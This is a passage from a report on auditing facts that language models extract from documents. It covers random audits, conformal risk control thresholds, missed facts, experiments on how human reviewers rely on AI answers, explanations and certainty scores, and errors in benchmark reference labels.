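| Error times reach | 4,251 | 5,137 | 4,608 | 5,216 |
| Separate estimates | 3,987 | 4,827 | 4,343 | 4,896 |
| Joint estimates | 4,005 | 4,845 | 4,363 | 4,900 |

The error-times-reach plan did worst in all four cases, even though it could use checks that the facts-only plan couldn't. It left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more of the original errors in place than joint estimates did. In the development data, more than a quarter of the errors needed more than one repair, but this plan counted them as fixed after a single entity check.

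The two better plans beat checking facts one by one by at most 1.8 points. The advantage was even smaller on a separate collection of documents, where separate estimates with GPT-4.1 left five more errors than checking facts only. The formal test of whether separate and joint estimates performed equally well was inconclusive. Checking whole facts is a reasonable default for most teams, and shared entities are worth adding only if someone estimates the chance of a complete repair.

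The simulation assumed that every check fixes all the errors it covers. When Lin and colleagues let some fixes fail, with success rates as low as 70%, the two better plans still had an advantage on average, but the smallest advantage was only 0.24 points.

A better score doesn't always improve an audit. In the development data, Lin and colleagues added a second model's judgement of whether the document supported each fact. This raised AUROC from 0.879 to 0.930 for GPT-4.1's facts, but brought no clear gain when the reviewer could check only 10% of them. With the original score, more than 98% of the facts in that queue were already wrong, so there was little room for improvement. When the reviewer could check 30%, the better score led to 71 more repairs. On the two held-out sets, it improved audits of GPT-4.1's facts at budgets of 20% and 30%, but clearly improved audits of Qwen's facts only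 at 30%.

These extractors were unusually inaccurate, with at most 53% of checkable facts correct. When Lin and colleagues removed wrong facts until 80% were correct, the gain for GPT-4.1 at the 10% budget rose from 9 repairs to 56. Good ranking probably matters more for accurate extractors, whose few errors are harder to find.

The benefit of a better score also depends on what counts as a "repair". With a 20% budget, the better score raised the number of GPT-4.1 errors dealt with from 1,658 to 1,685. But if the reviewer corrects a fact where a correct version exists and deletes it otherwise, the better score lowers the number corrected from 345 to 288. The rest are deletions, which remove errors but leave fewer facts in the database.

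### Random checks of accepted facts

Errors above the threshold stay hidden unless someone looks for them, most simply by checking a random sample of the accepted facts. If 1% of the accepted facts were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 with no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A reviewer who finds no errors in a sample of 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, a sample of *n* facts with no errors gives a limit of about 3/*n*, so the reviewer would need 600 to show that the rate is below about 0.5%. Finding one error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and finding three raises it to about 2.6%.

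In the batch, such a sample would cost $300. If the top group were 99.5% correct, the sample would contain one or two errors. If the group were only 97% correct, the sample would contain about nine, and the company would learn that it should check everything. Even reviewers who missed a fifth of the errors would probably find enough to notice the problem. If they found no errors, though, they could claim only that the true error rate is below about 1.25%.

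These limits assume that each sampled fact is independent evidence. Facts from one document tend to be right or wrong together, because a bad scan or confusing layout can affect them all. Gurram estimated that this roughly halved the information in the receipt data. Three hundred facts taken from a few documents might then provide only as much information as 150 independent ones, which doubles the limit to 2%. Taking one fact from each of 300 documents is better.

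An overall sample can also miss a problem in one part of the collection. In Munim and colleagues' system, 99.3% of all passed pages were correct, but in five villages the share was between 96.0% and 98.9%. They recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and an audit of its quick-checked pages. A company could do the same for new suppliers or forms.

The audited facts can then serve as labelled examples for updating the scores. Jin and colleagues point out that banks must already check samples of processed items, including those accepted automatically, which gives them a steady supply of these examples.

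A human audit can also reveal mistakes in the reference labels. Gurram had three people judge 149 accepted fields without seeing the automatic labels. Only two fields (1.3%) were wrong, although the automatic labels had implied an error rate close to 10%. Many of the supposed errors were correct answers that the scoring program had rejected, so the threshold was stricter than necessary.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

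A threshold that looks safe on a labelled sample may owe part of its result to luck. Conformal risk control is a way of choosing one that allows for this. Someone labels *n* facts that weren't used to build the score and sets a limit *α* for the chance that a new fact is both accepted and wrong. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

(1 + accepted facts that are wrong) ÷ (1 + *n*) ≤ *α*.

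Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next fact as wrong, which is the worst case. With 1,000 labelled facts and a limit of 0.5%, the reviewer can lower the threshold as long as it admits no more than four wrong facts, because (4 + 1)/1,001 is just under 0.5% and (5 + 1)/1,001 is over it. The proof depends on the fact that lowering the threshold never reduces the number of accepted errors.

The limit applies to the share of all facts that are both accepted and wrong, not to the error rate among accepted facts. If 70% of facts are accepted and 0.5% of all facts are both accepted and wrong, the error rate among accepted facts is 0.71%. Lowering the threshold can raise or lower that rate, so limiting it usually takes a stricter method called Learn-then-Test. This method applies the logic of the random sample to many possible thresholds and keeps only those for which the labelled results would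 be very unlikely if the true error rate were above the limit.

The more thresholds a reviewer tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck, so each test has to be stricter. Munim and colleagues tried 120 thresholds with an error limit of 1%. To pass at 95% confidence, a single threshold would need 299 accepted pages without an error, but when 120 are tried, each needs 775. Their method chose 0.989, almost the same as the 0.99 already in use. On the test villages, this threshold accepted 54.5% of pages, of which 99.2% were correct. Without the stricter test, the lowest threshold that appeared to meet the limit on the labelled villages was 0.965. It accepted 70.2% of pages, but only 98.7% of those were correct, below the 99% target.

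The mathematics is sound, but it rests on assumptions that document collections often break:

- The new facts must come from the same source as the labelled ones.
- Learn-then-Test, in its usual form, also needs the labelled facts to be independent of one another.
- The score must be fixed before anyone uses the labels to choose a threshold.

In an experiment on part of the receipt data, Gurram shows the effect of breaking the last condition. Fitting a flexible score and choosing its threshold on the same labels gave 41.6% coverage, but the error rate was 12.7%, above the 10% limit, and it exceeded that limit in 95% of repeated trials. Using separate documents for the two steps reduced coverage to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%.

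Stronger guarantees also leave more work for the reviewer. Gurram randomly split the 800 receipts into labelled and test halves 40 times, using a 10% limit each time.

| Method | Coverage | Error rate among accepted fields | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit holds on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 19 of 40 |
| Learn-then-Test, fields treated as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 1 of 40 |
| The same, corrected for fields that fail together | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0 of 40 |
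| Learn-then-Test, whole documents as the unit | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0 of 40 |

The first row uses a better score than the others, so not all of the drop comes from the guarantee. Still, a company relying on the average would have exceeded its limit almost half the time. The method in the last row uses the most realistic assumption, that documents are independent but fields aren't. It accepted very little, and nothing in 19 of the 40 trials.

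Some targets are impossible however good the method is. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a test for this. If a share *μ* of all facts is wrong and the accepted facts may have an error rate of at most *α*, the system must withhold at least (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*) of the facts. Even a perfect score, which would withhold only errors, could not go below this minimum. On Gurram's receipts, 51% of fields were wrong and the error limit was 10%, so at least 46% of fields had to go to review.

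Kotte also tested existing thresholds on new data with an overall error rate above the limit. The accepted answers exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. A method that was given the right answers as it went correctly certified none of the 16, but it saves no review, because a company using it has to find every right answer. For new documents, a fresh labelled sample matters more than the choice of statistical method.

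Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over the whole collection. Munim and colleagues' guaranteed threshold left five of the 15 test villages below 99%. Treating villages instead of pages as the independent units would fix this in principle, but the team had labels from only 14 other villages, too few to calculate a useful limit.

### Facts the model left out

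An omitted fact usually has no score, so neither a strict threshold nor a sample of accepted facts will reveal it. The totals for the worked batch exclude the cost of omissions. A hundred missing facts at $50 each would add $5,000 to every option, including full review of the extracted facts.

Missed facts can far outnumber the errors that a certainty score might catch. The reference labels in Lin and colleagues' development data contained 17,284 facts. The best of five extraction set-ups found 3,860 of them, and all five together found 6,131, or 35.5%. These figures don't apply to ordinary paperwork, because extracting many kinds of relation from prose is much harder than filling in an invoice form. But even a perfect audit of the extracted facts can reveal little about the facts that were missed.

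To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the document. A program can compare the number of extracted rows with a count printed in the table, or add up the extracted amounts and compare the sum with the stated total. If the documents have no such figures, a person can read a random sample of them in full and list what is missing. If 300 sampled documents have no omissions, the same arithmetic puts the share of incomplete documents below about 1%. Reading 300 documents takes much longer than checking 300 facts.

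A second extraction can recover some of what the first one missed. Lin and colleagues tried this on 50 documents with two extractors. Running the extraction again added 54 correct facts. Asking the models to reread randomly chosen parts of the text added 15, and directing them to parts that the first extraction had covered poorly added only five.

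## What reviewers do when shown scores and evidence

A threshold determines which facts a reviewer checks, but the reviewer still has to notice the errors. The worked example of review costs assumed that a check fixes 80% of them. In experiments where people checked what they believed was AI output, they caught between 31% and 82% of errors, depending on the kind of error and what appeared beside the answer.

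### Reliance and trust

Reviewers rely appropriately on an extractor if they accept its correct facts and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong fact is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. Trust is a willingness to depend on the system, which is a feeling. A reviewer who distrusts an extractor may still accept "412 randomised" because they have 200 more facts to check before the end of the day, and one who trusts it may open every link because the job requires it. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't measure how many errors a reviewer catches.

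Overall accuracy can't show whether reviewers catch errors. If 95 of 100 facts are right, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it makes 95 correct decisions but catches none of the five errors. An experiment has to report separately what reviewers did with the right facts and with the wrong ones.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and describes a stricter test, in which people answer before they see the AI's answer. The test counts how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were right keep their own answer when the AI is wrong. If a reviewer correctly reads 388 in the trial report and changes it to 412 after seeing the extracted value, the AI has caused an error. If the reviewer had already misread the number as 412, the agreement is a coincidence. Twenty of the 22 experiments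 asked people for their own answers first, but in ordinary review the extracted value is on the screen from the start.

Checking is a separate step between deciding how much to trust an answer and deciding whether to rely on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that people can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only the final decision, so it is often unclear which step failed.

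### Articles, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, ran the experiment closest to extraction review. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, extract five facts from each of three popular-science articles about threatened animals: the location of the study, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. All 15 answers were right, so the researchers also had the model write plausible wrong ones. They then asked 162 members of the public to mark answers as correct or incorrect. About 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

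Each person had one kind of help. A third could open the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs that a text search ranked as the best matches for the field and the answer, and the rest read an explanation written by a model.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
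| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the extracting AI, from 1 to 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The two calculated rows are derived from the others. A judgement is right if it accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, so accuracy minus the acceptance rate equals the share of wrong answers rejected minus the share of wrong answers accepted, both as percentages of all answers. For the full article, this difference is 14.2 points. The two shares add up to 30% because 30% of the answers were wrong, so people rejected wrong answers in 22.1% of all cases, which is 74% of the wrong answers.

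The differences in overall accuracy between the three groups could be due to chance, but people with explanations missed well over half of the errors. They didn't realise they were missing so many, and average confidence was almost the same in every group, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. The explanations also raised trust in the AI that had extracted the answers, although people trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

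Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation. Systems that gather information usually help people, while systems that also recommend a decision make them less attentive. But the wording of the experiment may have made the explanations look less helpful than they could be. The instructions said that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the prompt asked the model for a justification of the answer. The model still produced objections to some wrong answers, and the researchers left those in. For the other wrong answers, people read an argument for the answer and believed it was an independent check. A model prompted to look for faults, like the checker in Goh and Mueller's method, might have helped them more.

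The passages seem to be the best compromise, since they saved more than a quarter of the time without letting more errors through. But people with passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people with the full article, perhaps because three paragraphs weren't always enough to confirm an answer. For short answers such as a location, the kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations and somewhat more accurate than people with passages, though the latter difference could be due to chance.

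False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers behaved the same way with 1,000 facts, 50 of them wrong. With passages, they would catch about 40 errors and reject about 151 correct facts. With the full article, they would catch about 37 errors and reject about 87 correct facts, and with explanations, about 20 and 18. Someone would have to recheck every rejected fact, which would take up some of the time that passages save.

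These figures describe people who used the help provided. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who rarely or never opened it, or who rushed through an article. Reviewers at work can leave a link unopened, and the experiment doesn't show how often they would.

### Which errors people catch

In one of the CSIRO examples, a study in Scotland was listed as being in Alberta, Canada. Anyone who searches the source for an invented value like this can see that it is missing. Errors such as "412 randomised" are harder to spot because the value is in the source.

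Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several kinds of error on 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) The researchers wrote the statements, copying mistakes that language models had made on such tables. They used the first three tables to vary people's first impressions and scored answers on the other seven, four of which had incorrect statements.

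People caught 82% of values with a spelling mistake, such as two confused digits. They caught about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, where the number was real but belonged to another year or scope. They caught only 31% of values that were wrong only under the rules for what to count, although every screen showed the main rules at the bottom. Another table had a correct value that people could recognise as correct only if they knew the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and 21% judged it correctly. Each figure comes from very few tables, so the difficulty of a particular table may matter as much as the kind of error.

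The ultrasound study *Who Fails Where?* suggests letting automatic rules check dates and numbers, which its model mostly got right, and having people check the fields that need interpretation. The model got only 77.3% of category fields and 80.0% of text fields right, partly because it had to understand negations and match synonyms to a fixed list of terms. But people without training may be worst at finding these errors. A clinician would presumably do much better than Beck and colleagues' participants, so dividing the work this way makes sense only if the reviewers know the subject.

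The experiment also tested ways of making people more careful. Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they marked one as wrong. The extra work made them flag fewer values, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Overall accuracy barely changed. In real extraction work, a missed error stays in the record, while a correct value flagged by mistake is checked again, so it may be better to let reviewers flag a value with one keystroke and look up the replacement later. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

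The strongest predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier for 1,230 of them. People who liked AI missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct values but were more accurate overall. That advantage depends on how common errors are, and more than half of the scored statements were wrong. With an extractor that gets 98% of fields right, a reviewer who often rejects correct values could easily make more wrong decisions than one who accepts everything.

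People who first saw three correct values were as accurate on the next seven tables as people who first saw three wrong ones. This is mildly reassuring, but a reviewer of a good extractor might see hundreds of correct values in a row.

### A certainty score beside the evidence

Unlike these two experiments, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave people a certainty score, although the task was fact-checking. The 208 participants saw eight claims, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as building it takes. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. Depending on their group, participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or neither. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the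 verdict or do more research.

People reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the certainty score in 31.0%. Nearly two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, at most 28% of people followed links to outside sources. Putting the evidence in the same window probably explains much of the difference, and a review tool can do the same by showing the passage beside the extracted value. The task also encouraged people to read. In pilot sessions, people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict.

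The participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. By design, half of the verdicts at each certainty level were correct, so the score could not help participants choose which ones to use. Yet even with the evidence available, they used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty.

The experiment can't establish that seeing the score biased people's judgement, because the researchers didn't assign the scores at random. The scores came from the model's own uncertainty about each claim, which may have been lower where the evidence was clear. People who had never seen a score might therefore have hesitated over the same claims. The experiment also used only eight claims, two for each combination of certainty and correctness, so the peculiarities of one claim could account for much of the gap. A better test would show the same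 claim with a high score to some people and a low score to others.

The score also wasn't a certainty score as defined here. It was based on how the model divided its probability between possible answers, and nobody had calibrated it. For example, the AI called the windmill claim false with 31% certainty. If that verdict had a 31% chance of being right, "true" would be the better answer to a true-or-false question. The results therefore show how people respond to a percentage beside an answer, not whether a calibrated one would help them.

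People also made mistakes in using the evidence. Warren and colleagues withheld the sources' names, and some participants judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics. Reviewers of extracted facts usually know the source, but they could make a similar mistake by trusting a passage because it is full of figures, such as a table that a later amendment has replaced.

### More doubt without more editing

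Two smaller studies tested more elaborate displays of evidence, with opposite effects on trust. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that splits an AI's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out. Listing omissions is unusual, and without it reviewers normally have nothing on the screen to check for them.

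Twenty-six NASA researchers edited two AI-written texts of about 300 words on plans for Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links from sentences to their sources. They trusted the model less with PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22) but kept about as much of its text. On a scale where 1 means no changes, the average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

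The researchers taking part were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each text, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half mentioned lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the ordinary links. Martin-Boyle and colleagues excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some because they had hardly used the system and others because its slowness had prevented them from using it.

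The 0.75 is based on how many words people changed, so it doesn't establish overreliance. Someone who checked every sentence and found nothing wrong would score 1, the same as someone who read nothing. A person could also correct the one false number in a text and still score close to 1. The study shows that doubt didn't lead to more rewriting, but not whether people missed errors.

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found higher trust with a version of an AI tool that used colours to show how closely quotations matched their sources. The participants were 26 professionals, including journalists and film-makers, who developed stories about climate change with an AI that quoted research documents. In the coloured version, a green underline meant a strong match, yellow a partial one and red a weak one, and a click opened the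 document at the quoted words. The other version had plain quotations with numbered links to the documents. Average trust was 5.11 out of 7 with the colours and 4.58 without.

The colours attracted attention, but the evidence that they led to more checking is weaker. People moved the pointer over citations an average of 21.4 times in the coloured version, compared with 3.5 times in the plain version. Nearly all the movements in the coloured version were over the underlines, which the plain version didn't have. Movements over the numbered links, which both versions had, fell from about 90 to 30 across all participants. People opened sources 2.6 times on average, up from 1.8, but that increase could be due to chance. Only brief looks of under 30 seconds clearly became more common, rising from 0.35 to 1.31 per person.

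Xu and colleagues later examined all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found 79 faulty, including 37 that the AI had made up. They didn't examine the green ones in the same way or measure whether participants noticed the faulty quotations. A green underline means only that the quoted words are in the source, not that they support the claim. One participant described trusting the AI more after seeing a score of 100%, which suggests that at least some people read a match score as a certainty score.

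### Explaining the differences

The opposite effects on trust may reflect what people saw. PaperTrail drew attention to unsupported and missing claims, while about 94% of the quotations in the storytelling study were green. Both results make sense if people trust a system more when most of the signals are reassuring. The right level of trust depends on how accurate the system is, so neither an increase nor a decrease is good in itself.

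The results on explanations also conflict. Explanations made people miss more errors in the CSIRO experiment, but in the fact-checking experiment people with explanations used incorrect verdicts about as often as people without them. The most likely reason is that Irons and colleagues' participants had only an explanation, whereas Warren and colleagues' could compare it with the source documents, and some said this was how they spotted mistakes. Explanations still reduced reading, with 55% to 57% of the people who had one opening every evidence document, compared with 83% of those who didn't. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research, where explanations alone led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources reduced their reliance on wrong ones. A review tool should therefore show the source passage first and offer an explanation only alongside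 it.

None of these experiments resembles professional review of a good extractor. Irons and colleagues, Warren and colleagues, and Beck and colleagues recruited members of the public, and the two studies with professionals didn't measure errors caught. Lay participants are typical of the field, since Raees and Papangelis found them in 20 of their 22 experiments. The sessions lasted about an hour at most, so they can't show whether people learn where a system fails or stop looking after weeks without finding an error. Between 30% and 57% of the answers were wrong, compared with about 2% of the fields in Goh and Mueller's tests of GPT-5, and people who find an error every few minutes are probably more alert than people who find one a day. Nobody in these studies worked with calibrated scores for extracted facts, so we don't know how well professionals would use them over months.

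### Showing or hiding the score

None of the experiments described here compared reviewers who saw a certainty score with reviewers who didn't. Xu and colleagues came closest, but their coloured version also had clickable quotations, and the colours represented something other than certainty. Results from other tasks are mixed. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite experiments in which signs of uncertainty reduced overreliance or helped people catch errors, and one in which they reduced overreliance but slowed people down and didn't reliably improve appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis list a study in which showing uncertainty had no effect.

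The argument for hiding the score during review is that its main use is to select facts for review, and that step is already over. Once the reviewer opens the passage, it usually shows whether the fact is right, and a reminder that the value is 95% likely to be right can only encourage a quicker look. The harm would come from wrong facts with high scores, since these are the errors the score failed to flag. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of personal and moral advice, cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Similarly, a reviewer already convinced by a high score may not read the words around the value in the passage.

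Hiding scores from reviewers matters most in a random audit of accepted facts, where every score is high. In the earlier example, nine of the 300 audited facts were wrong. Reviewers who missed a fifth of those errors would still find about seven, enough to cause concern. If seeing the scores halved their catch rate, they would find only three or four, which the company might attribute to bad luck.

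The same bias could corrupt the labels used for recalibration. Suppose 800 of 1,000 facts scored 0.9 are correct, and reviewers miss half of the 200 errors because they trust the scores. They would label 900 facts correct, so the overconfident scores would look perfectly calibrated. Reviewers who don't see the scores can also miss errors, but they have no reason to miss more of them where the score is high.

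There are also good arguments for showing the score. A low score can make a reviewer look beyond the linked passage, as the share-holdings report requires. When a passage is ambiguous, a calibrated score is information the reviewer should use. Reviewers with limited time can also use scores to decide how long to spend on each fact.

A team can keep some of these benefits without showing a number. Blanchard and colleagues report that descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task, while general warnings that AI can make mistakes did little. The team could add a note beside the field for the number randomised, warning that the extractor sometimes returns the number screened. Reviewers would then know what error to look for, which they can't learn from a score of 0.93.

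If the queue is sorted by score, reviewers can infer hidden scores from its order. Reviewers who know that the least certain facts come first will relax as they go on. The team can shuffle each day's facts and mix in the random audit sample, so that a fact's place in the queue reveals little about its score.

A stricter method hides the extracted value as well. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) describes a dataset built this way to avoid automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. People first extracted comparisons of research methods from papers by hand. GPT-4 then checked their entries against the papers, and a person settled every disagreement. Raees and Papangelis also list techniques that improved appropriate reliance, including ones that make people think before accepting an AI's answer. But hiding the value gives up most of the time saved by automatic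 extraction. In the Bengali land records, quick checks of drafted values were 4.7 times faster than typing the records. Independent entry therefore makes sense mainly for a few critical fields, such as bank account numbers, and for the labelled samples used to test the scores.

A reasonable default for ordinary review is to show the value and its passage, ask the reviewer for a decision and only then reveal the score, so that it can't influence their first reading. If they accepted a fact with a very low score or rejected one with a very high score, the software can prompt them to check again. These experiments didn't test this arrangement, so a company should compare it with its current one.

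The company can run such a test by planting known errors in its normal work, showing the score to a random half of the reviewers, and comparing how many planted errors each group catches and how many correct facts it rejects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 planted errors in each group, and more if results vary widely between reviewers. The planted errors should include real values in the wrong role, with high scores and links to real passages, because invented numbers would be too easy to catch.

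## The unsolved problem of measuring whether model statements are accurate

Accuracy figures and calibrated scores both depend on reference labels, the answers that someone has chosen to treat as correct. In practice, a score of 80% is calibrated if about 80% of the facts given that score agree with the labels. Errors in the labels therefore affect the scores, and nobody can find those errors by studying the scores.

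Suppose an extractor returns 1,000 facts, 980 of them right, and 5% of the reference labels are wrong. If the label errors are independent of the extractor's errors, 49 of the right answers will differ from their labels, and measured accuracy will be 93.1%. Recalibration then fits the scores to that figure, so a fact with a 98% chance of being right gets a score of about 0.93. The ECE will look excellent because it is measured against the same labels. A company whose break-even threshold is 0.975 will check all these facts, although the checks cost more than they save.

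In this example, 49 of the 69 apparent errors are faults in the labels. Even a perfect score, giving 1 to every right fact and 0 to every wrong one, would have an AUROC of only 0.64 against these labels. The problem grows as extractors improve, because label faults make up a larger share of the apparent errors. If only 900 answers were right instead of 980, label faults would account for 45 of 145 apparent errors, less than a third.

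Label errors can also make an extractor look better than it is. If another model produced the labels and made the same mistake as the extractor about the trial report, both will give 412 as the number randomised, and the error will count as a correct answer.

### Agreement with a document, a reference answer and the world

In the earlier example of a typing error, the trial's staff randomised 383 people but the report gives 388. Suppose the person who made the reference labels then entered 412 by mistake. Each number is accurate by only one standard, because 383 matches the trial itself, 388 matches the report, and 412 matches the reference label.

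| Value returned | Agrees with the document | Agrees with the reference answer | Agrees with the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 388 | yes | no | no |
| 412 | no | yes | no |
| 383 | no | no | yes |

Extraction aims for agreement with the source document, but a benchmark measures agreement with a reference answer. That answer stands in for the document in an extraction benchmark and for the facts in a trivia benchmark, and it can be wrong in either case. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions written at OpenAI. For one question, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, so a model could faithfully repeat one of them and still be marked wrong.

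Directly checking whether a statement is true requires evidence from outside the document, so the result depends on the search. Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *FACTS & EVIDENCE*, built a tool that splits a text into claims, looks for evidence on the web and asks a model whether the evidence supports each claim. When they changed only the program that selects passages from the web pages, the F1 for finding false sentences in ChatGPT's answers rose from 0.46 to 0.84. Of the 30 wrong verdicts they examined, 16 were caused by poor evidence, eight by badly written claims and six by the model's judgement of the evidence. The tool used GPT-3.5, and a current model would probably judge better, but it would still need the right evidence.

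### How splitting changes accuracy

Suppose a model writes, "The trial screened 412 people at 12 hospitals in Spain and randomised 400." Only the last number is wrong. How accurate the sentence is depends on how the evaluator divides it into claims.

| Division | Claims | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Screening, randomisation | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Number screened, hospitals, country, number randomised | 4 | 3 | 75% |
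| The same four, plus "a trial took place", "the trial screened people", "hospitals took part" and "the trial randomised people" | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The model has made the same mistake in every row, and a reviewer has the same number of mistakes to correct. For the same reason, GPT-5 looked much more accurate on personal data when it was scored by field than when it was scored by whole text.

Splitting text into smaller claims doesn't reliably improve fact-checking. Metropolitansky and Larson cite three studies in which it did not consistently help, but Boonsanong and colleagues found that their tool did much worse without splitting.

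A method can also score well by choosing safe claims. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". One method might extract "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes". A checker would find nothing false in these claims, but they omit both numbers. Another method might extract the two numbers and leave out "iconic", which nobody can verify. To tell these methods apart, Metropolitansky and Larson list the pieces of information in the sentence, mark which ones are verifiable, and count how many of those the claims cover.

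When an extracted claim loses a detail from its source, a fact-checking system can reach the right verdict using the wrong evidence. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" could come from a sentence about Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A search might find a building architect named John Miller, and the system would then correctly mark the claim as supported, but with evidence about a different man.

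People don't fully agree even on which sentences contain something to check. In a study by Metropolitansky and Larson, three annotators sorted 6,490 sentences from an AI assistant's answers. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final one. All three knew the field and had two practice rounds to settle their differences.

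Anyone comparing two extractors should therefore set the list of claims or fields before looking at either output. Reporting the number of distinct errors per document also helps. That number is one in every row of the table because adding true claims doesn't change it.

### Faults in the labels

Goh and Mueller wanted to compare models on public extraction benchmarks and found that many of the models' apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. Every benchmark they reviewed had a substantial number of wrong or inconsistent labels. Some are plainly wrong. In one message, a student is asked to answer some questions "before the examination date, 18/01/1960", and the date is labeled as a date of birth. In another, 40567 is given as the place to sign up for a course but is labeled as a ZIP code.

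Other labels contradict each other. In a set of financial texts, "assets" is labeled a financial entity in a sentence about one takeover but not in a nearly identical sentence about another. Louisiana is labeled a political entity in one text, while Texas is labeled a location in another. No extractor can match labels like these except by luck, so they limit the accuracy any system can reach.

In a third group, the task is unclear. One lease starts on January 1, 2006 and lasts nine years and two months. The label for its end date is a clause about the French Commercial Code. This label is certainly wrong, but the instructions don't specify whether a model should calculate the date or leave the field blank.

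Goh and Mueller also relied on judgement in their corrections. One message tells a patient to use a 16-digit number to complete a booking on a "secured portal". The number is labelled as a credit card number, but they consider a reference code more plausible. A careful reader could agree with the label. They also removed five ambiguous fields from their version of the financial set and merged two others. This makes the results more reliable, but the test is now easier than a job that needs the removed fields. They used leading models to help find suspicious labels, which works less well where the models would make the same mistake as the label.

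Wei and colleagues estimated how common faulty questions and answers are in the SimpleQA benchmark, where two people had independently given the same answer to every question. A third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Of the 56, 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the third person's. The other 28 were due to real problems in the benchmark, such as a question about the distance between two cities that didn't specify whether to drive or fly. The benchmark's error rate was therefore about 3%, even after unusually careful checking.

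### Facts the labels can't settle

In Lin and colleagues' study of knowledge graphs, the scoring program first matches the two entities in each extracted fact to entities in the reference labels. If it can't match both, it can't mark the fact right or wrong, so the fact is unverifiable. Of the 8,413 facts Claude Sonnet 5 returned, 3,881 agreed with the labels, 3,468 disagreed and 1,064 were unverifiable. The model's precision, the share of returned facts that are right, depends on how the unverifiable facts are counted.

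| Treatment of unverifiable facts | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 0.461 | 0.414 |
| Leave them out | 0.528 | 0.510 |
| Count them as right | 0.588 | 0.603 |

Claude is clearly better under the first rule and slightly worse under the last. A buyer who saw only one row would not know that the ranking depended on the scoring rule.

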